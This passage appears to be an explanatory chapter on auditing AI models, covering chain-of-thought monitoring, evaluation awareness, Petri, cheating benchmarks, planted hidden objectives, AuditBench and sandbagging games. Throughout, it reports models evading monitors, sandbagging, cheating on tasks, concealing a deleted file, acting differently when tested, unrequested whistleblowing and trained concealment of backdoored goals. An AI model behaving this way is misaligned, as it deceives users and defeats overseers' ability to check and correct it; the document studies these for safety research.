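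This separation is easiest when a task needs little written reasoning, and the range of such tasks is growing. Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models with written reasoning turned off. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold, measured by how long the task takes a person.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings rest largely on tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's launch announcement mentions only tests of this kind. But the lower monitorability scores in the system card come from tests in which Astra wasn't told to hide anything, so monitorability also fell under non-adversarial conditions.

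The best argument for continuing to read chains of thought is that Astra still seems unable to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it can conceal such reasoning in unrelated text. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that did this well would be hard to catch.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This finding matters beyond the organisations with access to Mythos because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

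Anthropic also looked for thoughts that a model may not write down. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A judge found that this had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour.

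### Does a mismatch show intent?

A mismatch is evidence that an answer came from somewhere other than the written steps, but it doesn't show that the model meant to mislead anyone. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 was false, but learning to do sums separately from learning to explain them is enough to produce that error.

Even in the cosine case, we can't tell from the graph whether Haiku was trying to please the user or had merely learned that worked solutions tend to end at the stated answer. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for sycophancy or for using hints direct the model's attention to the 4, but their graphs don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. OpenAI is similarly cautious about the coding tests, where Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI calls this wording more ambiguous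 but not necessarily deliberate obfuscation.

Evidence of intent would have to show that the model represents the real reason and leaves it out because of who might read the text. Some of OpenAI's results come closer to this. Just telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could make it shorten the chain disproportionately, and in some cases it tried to evade the monitor without being told to. A general habit of brevity wouldn't explain a change that depends on the reader. Researchers could test this further by suppressing the model's internal representation of the monitor and checking whether the missing reasoning returns.

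Misbehaviour that is easy to spot doesn't indicate good intentions. In one test with a secret side task, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but a monitor that saw only their actions caught Astra more often. OpenAI attributes this to Astra being worse at hiding the leak, not to it trying less hard.

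## How does external auditing differ from circuit tracing?

Changing the user's hint in the cosine problem was a small external audit in the sense that it used only prompts and outputs, although Haiku's own developer ran it. In AI policy debates, "external audit" usually means an examination by someone other than the developer. People often confuse the two meanings, but an audit can be external in one sense and not the other.

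"External" can describe either the method or the examiner. Anthropic audits its own models by their behaviour before releasing them, while outside researchers have traced circuits in Gemma 2 2B, which they could do without Google's help because the weights are public. It helps to use "external auditing" only for judging a model by its behaviour, and to call an outside examiner an "independent auditor".

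External auditors also vary in how independent they are. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested two Claude models in early summer 2025, while Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. Each company was testing models it had not built, but those models belonged to a competitor.

### What an auditor can see

An independent auditor may get to see a lot or very little. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

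- Black-box: the auditor can send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box: the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities of the next token.
- White-box: the auditor has the weights, activations and gradients, and can train the model further.
- De facto white-box: the auditor can run any white-box procedure on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights.
- Outside-the-box: the auditor gets information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests.

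Circuit tracing needs full or de facto white-box access, because it records activations and runs a backward pass through the model. A behavioural audit can work with black-box access, though outside-the-box information helps an auditor choose what to test.

At the start of 2024, all publicly known outside audits of leading closed models were black-box, and auditors received limited documentation at most. By 2026, some evaluators had considerably more access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran tests with the cyber safety classifiers turned off. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying a security incident. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 worth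 of free API credits. They had 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, the second time to provide a more complete set of transcripts after the team pointed out gaps. The auditors therefore still depended on the developer for their evidence. Transcripts also contain only text, so they can't be used for circuit tracing.

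### Designing a behavioural audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI agent cheats when it gets an ordinary task. The audit has five steps:

1. State the concern precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would usually agree on whether it occurred. UK AISI, the British institute, counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.
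2. Build scenarios that give the model an opportunity to cheat and some reason to do so.
3. Run the model several times on each scenario. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different behaviour.
4. Score each run. A second model often does this, and people check a sample of its verdicts.
5. Estimate the rate and how uncertain it is.

If *k* of *n* independent runs involve cheating, the estimated rate is p = k/n, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

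p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 10 cases in 200 runs, the rate is 5% and the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 8%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many runs.

The formula fails when the audit finds no cases, because it gives an interval of zero width. The auditor can instead calculate the highest true rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance. If the true rate is p, the chance of no cases in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 200 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. If a model cheats once in 10,000 runs, an audit of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. A popular model may do far more than 10,000 tasks a day, so it could still cheat every day.

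Repeated runs of one scenario also tend to resemble each other. If each scenario has *m* runs and the correlation between them is ρ, then *n* runs in total provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 125 runs are equivalent to about 42 independent runs. More repeats improve the estimate for the scenarios already tested, but the auditor needs more scenarios to learn more about what the model does elsewhere.

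Scoring errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 0.5% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of those cases but also flags 1% of the runs without it. About two thirds of the judge's flags will then be false alarms. Missed cases instead lower the measured rate, which is why UK AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

### Automated audits with Petri

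Building scenarios by hand is slow because an auditor has to invent a company, write its emails, set up tools for the agent and read the transcripts. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates most of this. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" in plain English, such as a request to find out whether a model will deceive a user to reach its goal. An auditor model then plans an approach and starts a conversation with the target model. It plays the user, makes up tools and returns fake results when the target uses them. If an approach fails, it can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model scores each transcript on traits such as deception and sycophancy, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones.

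Petri can also help identify what causes a behaviour. In its first trial, on 14 models and 111 seed instructions, some models that came across wrongdoing at a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic varied the scenario one factor at a time. Models reported less often when the instructions gave them less autonomy, when the company's leaders weren't involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Yet some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they were partly following the pattern of a familiar story. The experiments are good evidence about which parts of the prompt matter, but the scores can't show whether that suggestion is right, because it is about what happens inside the model.

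In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each tried 181 seed instructions on every target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Scoring the same transcript three times mainly shows how much the judges disagree, so these scores provide less evidence than scores from 1,086 separate transcripts would. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. If half the seed instructions gave a model no opportunity to deceive anyone, its average deception score would be low however dishonest it was. Anthropic therefore considers the scores meaningful mainly for comparing models.

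Even comparisons between models can mislead. Anthropic notes that one model may have a lower failure rate than another partly because auditors haven't found the version of a scenario most likely to make it fail.

Petri has been part of Anthropic's assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

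### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

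Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so different patterns of cheating can produce the same figure. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheated in one run out of five on a single scenario and never on the other 24, or that it cheated very occasionally on many scenarios. For Gemini's average to be 62.8%, its rates on the 25 scenarios have to add up to 15.7. No rate can exceed 1, so Gemini must have cheated at least once in at least 16 scenarios.

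The gap between those two models is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a modest difference between it and another model near the top might disappear if the test were repeated.

These rates support the claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra on these scenarios, with these tools and instructions. They don't imply that Astra will cheat in 0.8% of its real work, because the 25 scenarios aren't a random sample of that work. They also don't show why either model cheats. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the results harder to game but harder for outsiders to check. According to Faisal, the company pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

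A small change in wording can make a large difference to a cheating rate. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told a model from OpenAI's Astra series that the task was a test of its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 runs, won 19 of them and never disclosed the program in its final output. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In the next five runs, Astra never used the program and lost every game. Zero uses in five runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but even that is far below the original 20 out of 20. Some of what looked like cheating was probably a different reading of the instructions, though Astra's failure to mention the program is harder to explain that way.

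### One output or a rate

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, while an audit estimates how often a behaviour occurs over a set of scenarios. If an auditor found that a model cheats in 5% of runs, a graph might help to explain a decisive token in one of the cheating runs, but it couldn't show whether the others had the same cause. The audit couldn't show whether the model recognised the rule it was breaking, however many runs it included.

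| | Circuit tracing | Behavioural audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answered | Which internal steps led to this output? | How often does the model do this in these scenarios? |
| Access needed | Weights, activations and gradients | Prompts and outputs |
| Unit of evidence | One graph, with interventions to test it | One scored run |
| Coverage | One token on one prompt; useful for about a quarter of the prompts tried on Haiku | Hundreds or thousands of runs, but only in situations that someone thought to test |
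| Cost | About 3,800 GPU hours to train a CLT for a 9-billion-parameter model, then an hour or two of grouping per graph | Minutes of a researcher's time per idea with Petri, plus usage fees, which can be high |
| Typical error | A plausible mechanism that the model doesn't use, or a missing step | A missed situation, a wrong verdict, or a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test |

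Both methods have limited coverage. Researchers can run Petri on thousands of scenarios, but the number of possible scenarios is practically unlimited. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said after its exchange with OpenAI that no single research team could explore them all.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, mainly because a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. For example, a model might have a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and an auditor who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to type it. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor also can't see the system's separate parts, so if a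 chatbot declines to answer, they may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its reply.

White-box access gives an auditor more ways to search for failures. A backward pass, which circuit tracing also uses, can estimate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such searches on open models and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. An auditor can also disturb the activations directly, which may expose a failure that is hard to trigger with text. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden, since a small number of harmful examples can sometimes undo almost all of that training.

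The paper's case for interpretability is weaker. It gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues say that if a classifier couldn't predict the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of sample conversations. But the classifier may have failed because it used the wrong method, even if the activations contain the information. A capable model will also almost certainly represent something the user has just told it, whether or not it affects the answer.

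Developers' most obvious objection to deeper access is that leaked weights would reveal valuable trade secrets and could help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work through a restricted interface or in a secure room at the developer's offices, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. A secure room seems workable for a small team. The interface is harder to build because some internal values could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. One proposal is for auditors to develop their tests on a mock model and for the developer to run them on the real one.

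The resources required are a bigger obstacle for circuit tracing than for the other white-box methods. An auditor with access to a closed model's weights would still have to train a transcoder for it or trust the developer's. Gradient searches and fine-tuning don't need one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works the same way on any kind of model, avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and provides direct evidence about the system that people will use. The paper disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it seems to, since it leaves open when auditors need more access, and they agree that black-box queries are useful.

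Sceptics can also object that the white-box tools aren't good enough yet. Circuit tracing leaves out attention steps and can include unfaithful shortcuts, and Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has managed to analyse large models thoroughly. But an auditor can attack a model with gradients or fine-tune it without understanding its computation, so these doubts weaken only part of the case for access. Researchers can test whether interpretability tools help in practice by giving a model a hidden behaviour and seeing which auditors find it.

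### When the model recognises the test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. This guarantee holds only if the model behaves the same way during a test as it does in practice. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is probably being tested and may then behave better than it otherwise would.

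Models' awareness that they are being evaluated has already made some results hard to use. The research organisation Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 and found low rates of deception, but it couldn't rule out that this awareness was part of the reason (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explains in the system card, in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that the model often said it was in a test and had probably noticed in other runs without saying so.

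Auditors can try to make their tests more realistic. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor model to rewrite before the target sees them, and Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models showed evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took unrequested action less often, but apparently because the temptation was so well hidden in the more realistic scenarios that they overlooked it.

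Some clues can't be removed without ruining the test. A blackmail scenario, for example, has to include something to blackmail someone with. The classifier and the revisions also targeted only awareness that models put into words. In later work on cheating, Anthropic gave the auditor model real system prompts, tools and code. In side-by-side comparisons, a judge then mistook the audit for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The cheating rate didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about cheating tests, but the audits were still fairly easy to tell apart from real use.

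Access to a model's internals allows a more direct experiment, which is to keep the prompt the same and change how strongly the model represents it as a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hua, who has worked on a similar project, describes how the team found directions in the model's activations that were related to being tested. Some were SAE features, including one for AI safety, and they became active more often over the course of the model's later training. Others came from pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as either fiction or real. The team then used activation steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracts it:

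x′ = x − αv

Here x is the activation vector, v is the direction for "this is a test", and α sets how strongly to suppress it.

The team suppressed the directions in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, including a series of emails that give it an opportunity for blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 then mentioned being in a test much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic concluded that recognising a test influences some of the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. Even with the suppression, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

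This is good evidence that the ordinary test scores made Sonnet 4.5 look somewhat safer than it was, but it doesn't give a corrected score. The steering may not have removed all of the model's awareness, and it may have changed other things. For example, a feature for AI safety could contribute to the model's caution, so suppressing it might increase misbehaviour even if the model hadn't recognised the test. This objection applies less to the directions from fictional and real scenarios. The experiment shows that these directions affect behaviour, but it didn't use circuit tracing to find which parts of a prompt reveal the test or how the model gets from there to a safer answer.

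In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the commentator Zvi argues that evaluation awareness isn't the main reason for the model's better scores. The model also improved on tests that it couldn't have recognized as tests, because their situations could just as easily occur in real use. This argument is strong for everyday situations but weaker for the blackmail scenarios, which look like tests because almost nothing like them happens in ordinary use.

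## Do internal tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Nobody can tell how much an audit of an ordinary model missed, because there is no full list of the model's faults. In an auditing game, researchers avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular fault and not to admit to it, then giving the model to auditors who don't know what to look for. If auditors who can examine the model's internals find the fault more often than auditors who can only prompt it, the internal tools have helped.

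### Planting a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game is in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The hidden objective is to exploit a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of fine-tuning. In this process, a second model, the reward model, scores the assistant's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model learns from human ratings and can make systematic mistakes. An assistant that has learned about those mistakes could score well with responses that no user would want.

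Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes. One is that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

1. They trained it on synthetic documents, such as blog posts and academic papers, that discuss the 52 mistakes as the findings of a fictional Oxford study.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes in its responses.
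3. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The finished model also exploited the remaining five mistakes, which its training had never rewarded, and new ones that the researchers described to it only during testing. The behaviours have nothing in common except their supposedly high scores, which is good evidence that the model had learned to pursue high scores in general and not just 47 separate habits.

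### How three of the four teams found it

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team had no training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams correctly named the reward-model mistakes as the cause and identified all 52 behaviours, but the team without training data failed.

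Behavioural probing gave auditors useful hints. They catalogued odd responses, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, and asked the model to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's response and the model continues it. When those words looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes added that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

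The teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the mistakes. They could then read the full list there or prompt the model for all the information it could give on the subject.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find those documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and examined the features that became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model mistakes, and the training samples that activated it most were the incriminating documents.

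The team could have succeeded without looking inside the model, although its method at first looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding. When Anthropic used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning, the search found the documents equally well.

The SAE did have an advantage when the investigation started from the odd behaviour. A semantic search of the training data for the chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model mistakes as well as cooking. Switching the reward-model features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate, a causal link that searching the training data can't establish.

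Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how four teams performed relative to each other. It also notes that a real model's fault may not come from a few documents that explain it. The documents in this experiment also made the model easier to audit by prompting. When the researchers let it write freely from an empty prompt, 2.4% of its texts revealed information about the mistakes. Anthropic considers this a side effect of how it planted the objective.

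### Tracing the objective through the model

The researchers who did the Haiku case studies also made attribution graphs for this model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on general text that included the fictional documents but no chat transcripts. One feature was active almost only on text about the fictional study and the mistakes it describes.

They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements. In chat format, the feature was active on all 100, whatever the subject. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the 52 mistakes concerns poems. Training had apparently tied the idea of reward-model mistakes to the assistant character as a whole.

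The graphs show how this leads to particular behaviours. One supposed mistake is a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model adds such a verse about 85% of the time, even though training never rewarded it. In the graph, features for the chat format activate the reward-model features, which combine with poetry features to activate features for adding to a text that seems finished. When the team suppressed the reward-model features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

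Another graph traces the irrelevant advice at the end of a list of law schools to the reward-model features. In 50 samples, the model urged the user to call the emergency number 911 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

The graph was different when the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup and answered "Chocolate". The path from the reward-model features to that answer was weak, and stronger paths came from ordinary recipe features. Training had rewarded this behaviour directly, so the model seems to have learned a habit of suggesting chocolate in addition to its general objective. Pushing the reward-model features to negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables". From the outside, the soup and the poem look like two results of the same objective, but the graphs show that the objective matters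 much more for the poem.

But the team knew the objective before it made the graphs, and had trained its transcoder on the documents that describe the objective. The study is evidence that attribution graphs can explain a hidden objective once someone knows what it is, but it didn't test whether they can reveal an unknown one.

The team warned that its method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. For example, if one model in ten has a dangerous objective, and a method finds 30% of such objectives with no false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability of a dangerous objective from 10% to only about 7%.

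### Auditing without the documents

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and released the result with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, December 2025). Two techniques that had revealed information about reward-model mistakes in the original model essentially failed on the replica. Having the original model write the user's side of a conversation had revealed such information in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%.

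The team also examined the replica with an existing SAE that had not been trained on the fictional documents. One feature was active both on those documents and when the model exploited a mistake, such as by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. This is promising, but in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might well have overlooked it. The team didn't run an auditing game and doesn't know whether the feature would have helped auditors.

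Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the original Haiku model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, this time with AI agents as auditors. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

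Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to any training data, which no earlier tool had reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found descriptions of the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. An SAE trained without the fictional documents didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the 52 behaviours. The SAE in the 2025 game was trained on the documents, which probably explains part of its success.

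The NLA also had help because it started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained the secret. An NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. NLAs didn't help agents that could search the early training data, because those agents found the documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all of the training data did worse than agents with only the early part. The agents with full access expected the fault to come from later training and searched mostly there.

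More training doesn't always make a natural language autoencoder (NLA) a better auditing tool. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, identify whether a hint had misled a model, and catch a fabrication the model didn't admit. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some fell when training continued.

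### AuditBench

All of these results concern one objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) is a much broader test with 14 hidden behaviours. They include flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, scepticism about AI regulation, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The team planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it either on chats that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it. It also trained the models not to confess, either using only examples of good concealment or using a method called KTO, which also penalised examples of confession. With 14 behaviours, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

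The auditor is an investigator agent, an AI system that questions the model and uses tools. This one ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team tested 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs of each on every model. In the default configuration the agent could only chat with the model and set its instructions. The other twelve each added one tool:

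- Four used unusual kinds of prompting, or the results of tests that Petri had already run.
- Three were scaffolded versions of the prompting tools, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.
- Five were white-box tools: an SAE, an activation oracle, two kinds of activation steering, and the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer to show which tokens the model favours at that point.

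| Configuration | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only (default) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's messages, or plain text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of Petri's tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded writing of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In March, Sheshadri and colleagues had reported about 37% for the default agent and above 50% for the best scaffolded tools. They later found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The main conclusions didn't change.

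The three best tools are all black-box tools. The model that flatters Anthropic researchers illustrates why. It behaves normally with everyone else, and the default agent rarely discovered the flattery. No white-box tool helped. When the model was made to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. The SAE, the oracle and the logit lens read activations only from 50 generic prompts, which probably contained nothing to trigger the behaviour.

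### Asking a model about another model's activations

The two strongest white-box tools in AuditBench were activation oracles and a form of steering that pushes the model towards confessing. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, researchers used one on a model trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They could uncover the word by questioning the oracle about the model's activations.

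The full paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), describes training the oracle on tasks with known answers, such as working out what instructions a model had received, classifying the text the model was reading, or predicting the surrounding text. More data and a wider variety of tasks both improved the oracle's answers to new kinds of questions.

The oracle's best result in AuditBench was on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The team had trained this behaviour into the model with documents and used the weaker training against confession. The default agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with the oracle found it in 14. (The original figures were 0% and 88%.) The improvement is large, but two of the scaffolded black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 of 16 each. The result with the SAE was 8 of 16.

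Oracles can also mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes to a question's wording shifted their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle produced a confident but false story about memorable brand names when the question was about bypassing an electronic lock. An auditor who asks whether a model is hiding something may get a plausible answer that comes from the question rather than the activations. The simple training recipe for these oracles probably made both problems worse.

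### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the AuditBench tools without an investigator agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts and had a judge who knew the hidden behaviour decide whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this test didn't make the agent more successful. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three causes.

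Agents often don't use a good tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often prefilled words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the helper model tries many different prompts, so the agent doesn't have to think of them.

Noisy results can also distract an agent from a method that already works. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them. Agents that read Petri's results questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent did. They found some behaviours that the default agent usually missed, but missed others that it would have found.

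The last cause is that recognising evidence is much easier for someone who knows the answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. Its SAE features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint in hindsight, but the agents asked generic coding questions and never checked for the cheat. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Another model gets peppier as a conversation goes on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even though Petri's summaries described it directly.

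The gap might shrink with a better investigator, since Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model. Until someone tests that, AuditBench measures how useful these tools are to one agent, not how much information they contain.

### How far the result reaches

AuditBench doesn't show whether circuit tracing helps auditors, because none of its 13 configurations included attribution graphs. The SAE tool lists which features are active but doesn't trace how they lead to an output. Graphs might not have done well either, because a graph explains an output that someone has already singled out, and the agent's main difficulty was often getting the model to show the behaviour at all.

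The results also depend heavily on how the team trained the models. The white-box tools helped with only one of the four training combinations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the team planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. With the same training against confession, the tools made almost no difference for behaviours planted with demonstrations. With KTO, the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and by 3.8 for models trained on demonstrations.

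The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on how the behaviour was planted. It found more than 80% of the behaviours planted with documents, probably because a model that has learned to predict descriptions of its own behaviour will sometimes write them out. On models trained on demonstrations and with KTO, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points. The results for demonstrations may be the better guide to faults that arise by accident during ordinary training, since those are unlikely to come with documents describing them, but nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour is most like a real one.

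Fine-tuning a model to have one specific behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations. This may make planted behaviours easier to find with internal tools than behaviours that develop gradually throughout training. If so, even the modest gains from white-box tools in AuditBench could overstate how much these tools help find behaviours that were not planted.

AuditBench also doesn't penalise false alarms. An agent loses no marks for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so it doesn't test whether an agent can conclude that a model is fine, which a real auditor has to be able to do.

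### Telling a weak model from one that underperforms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, and auditors had to decide which were sandbagging. Two of the models did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion.

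The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, using prompting, transcripts and probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. One of the harmless models was a copy of the small, trusted model they were using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.

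Internal evidence could have helped the auditors. They had trained probes to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and the probes gave clearly higher scores for the sandbagging model they missed. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as frequent double negatives, and the auditors couldn't establish what the probes were detecting. They set this evidence aside and concluded that this model was the only one anyone should deploy. AI agents therefore aren't the only auditors that fail to use evidence they have, although these auditors had good reasons for caution.

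In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct answer greatly improved the scores of the model they had missed, and they identified it. Later analysis showed that this would also have worked on the other sandbagging model, but the auditors ran out of time. Training was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because the scores of harmless models sometimes rose too. In the end, the auditors were right about two of the five models.

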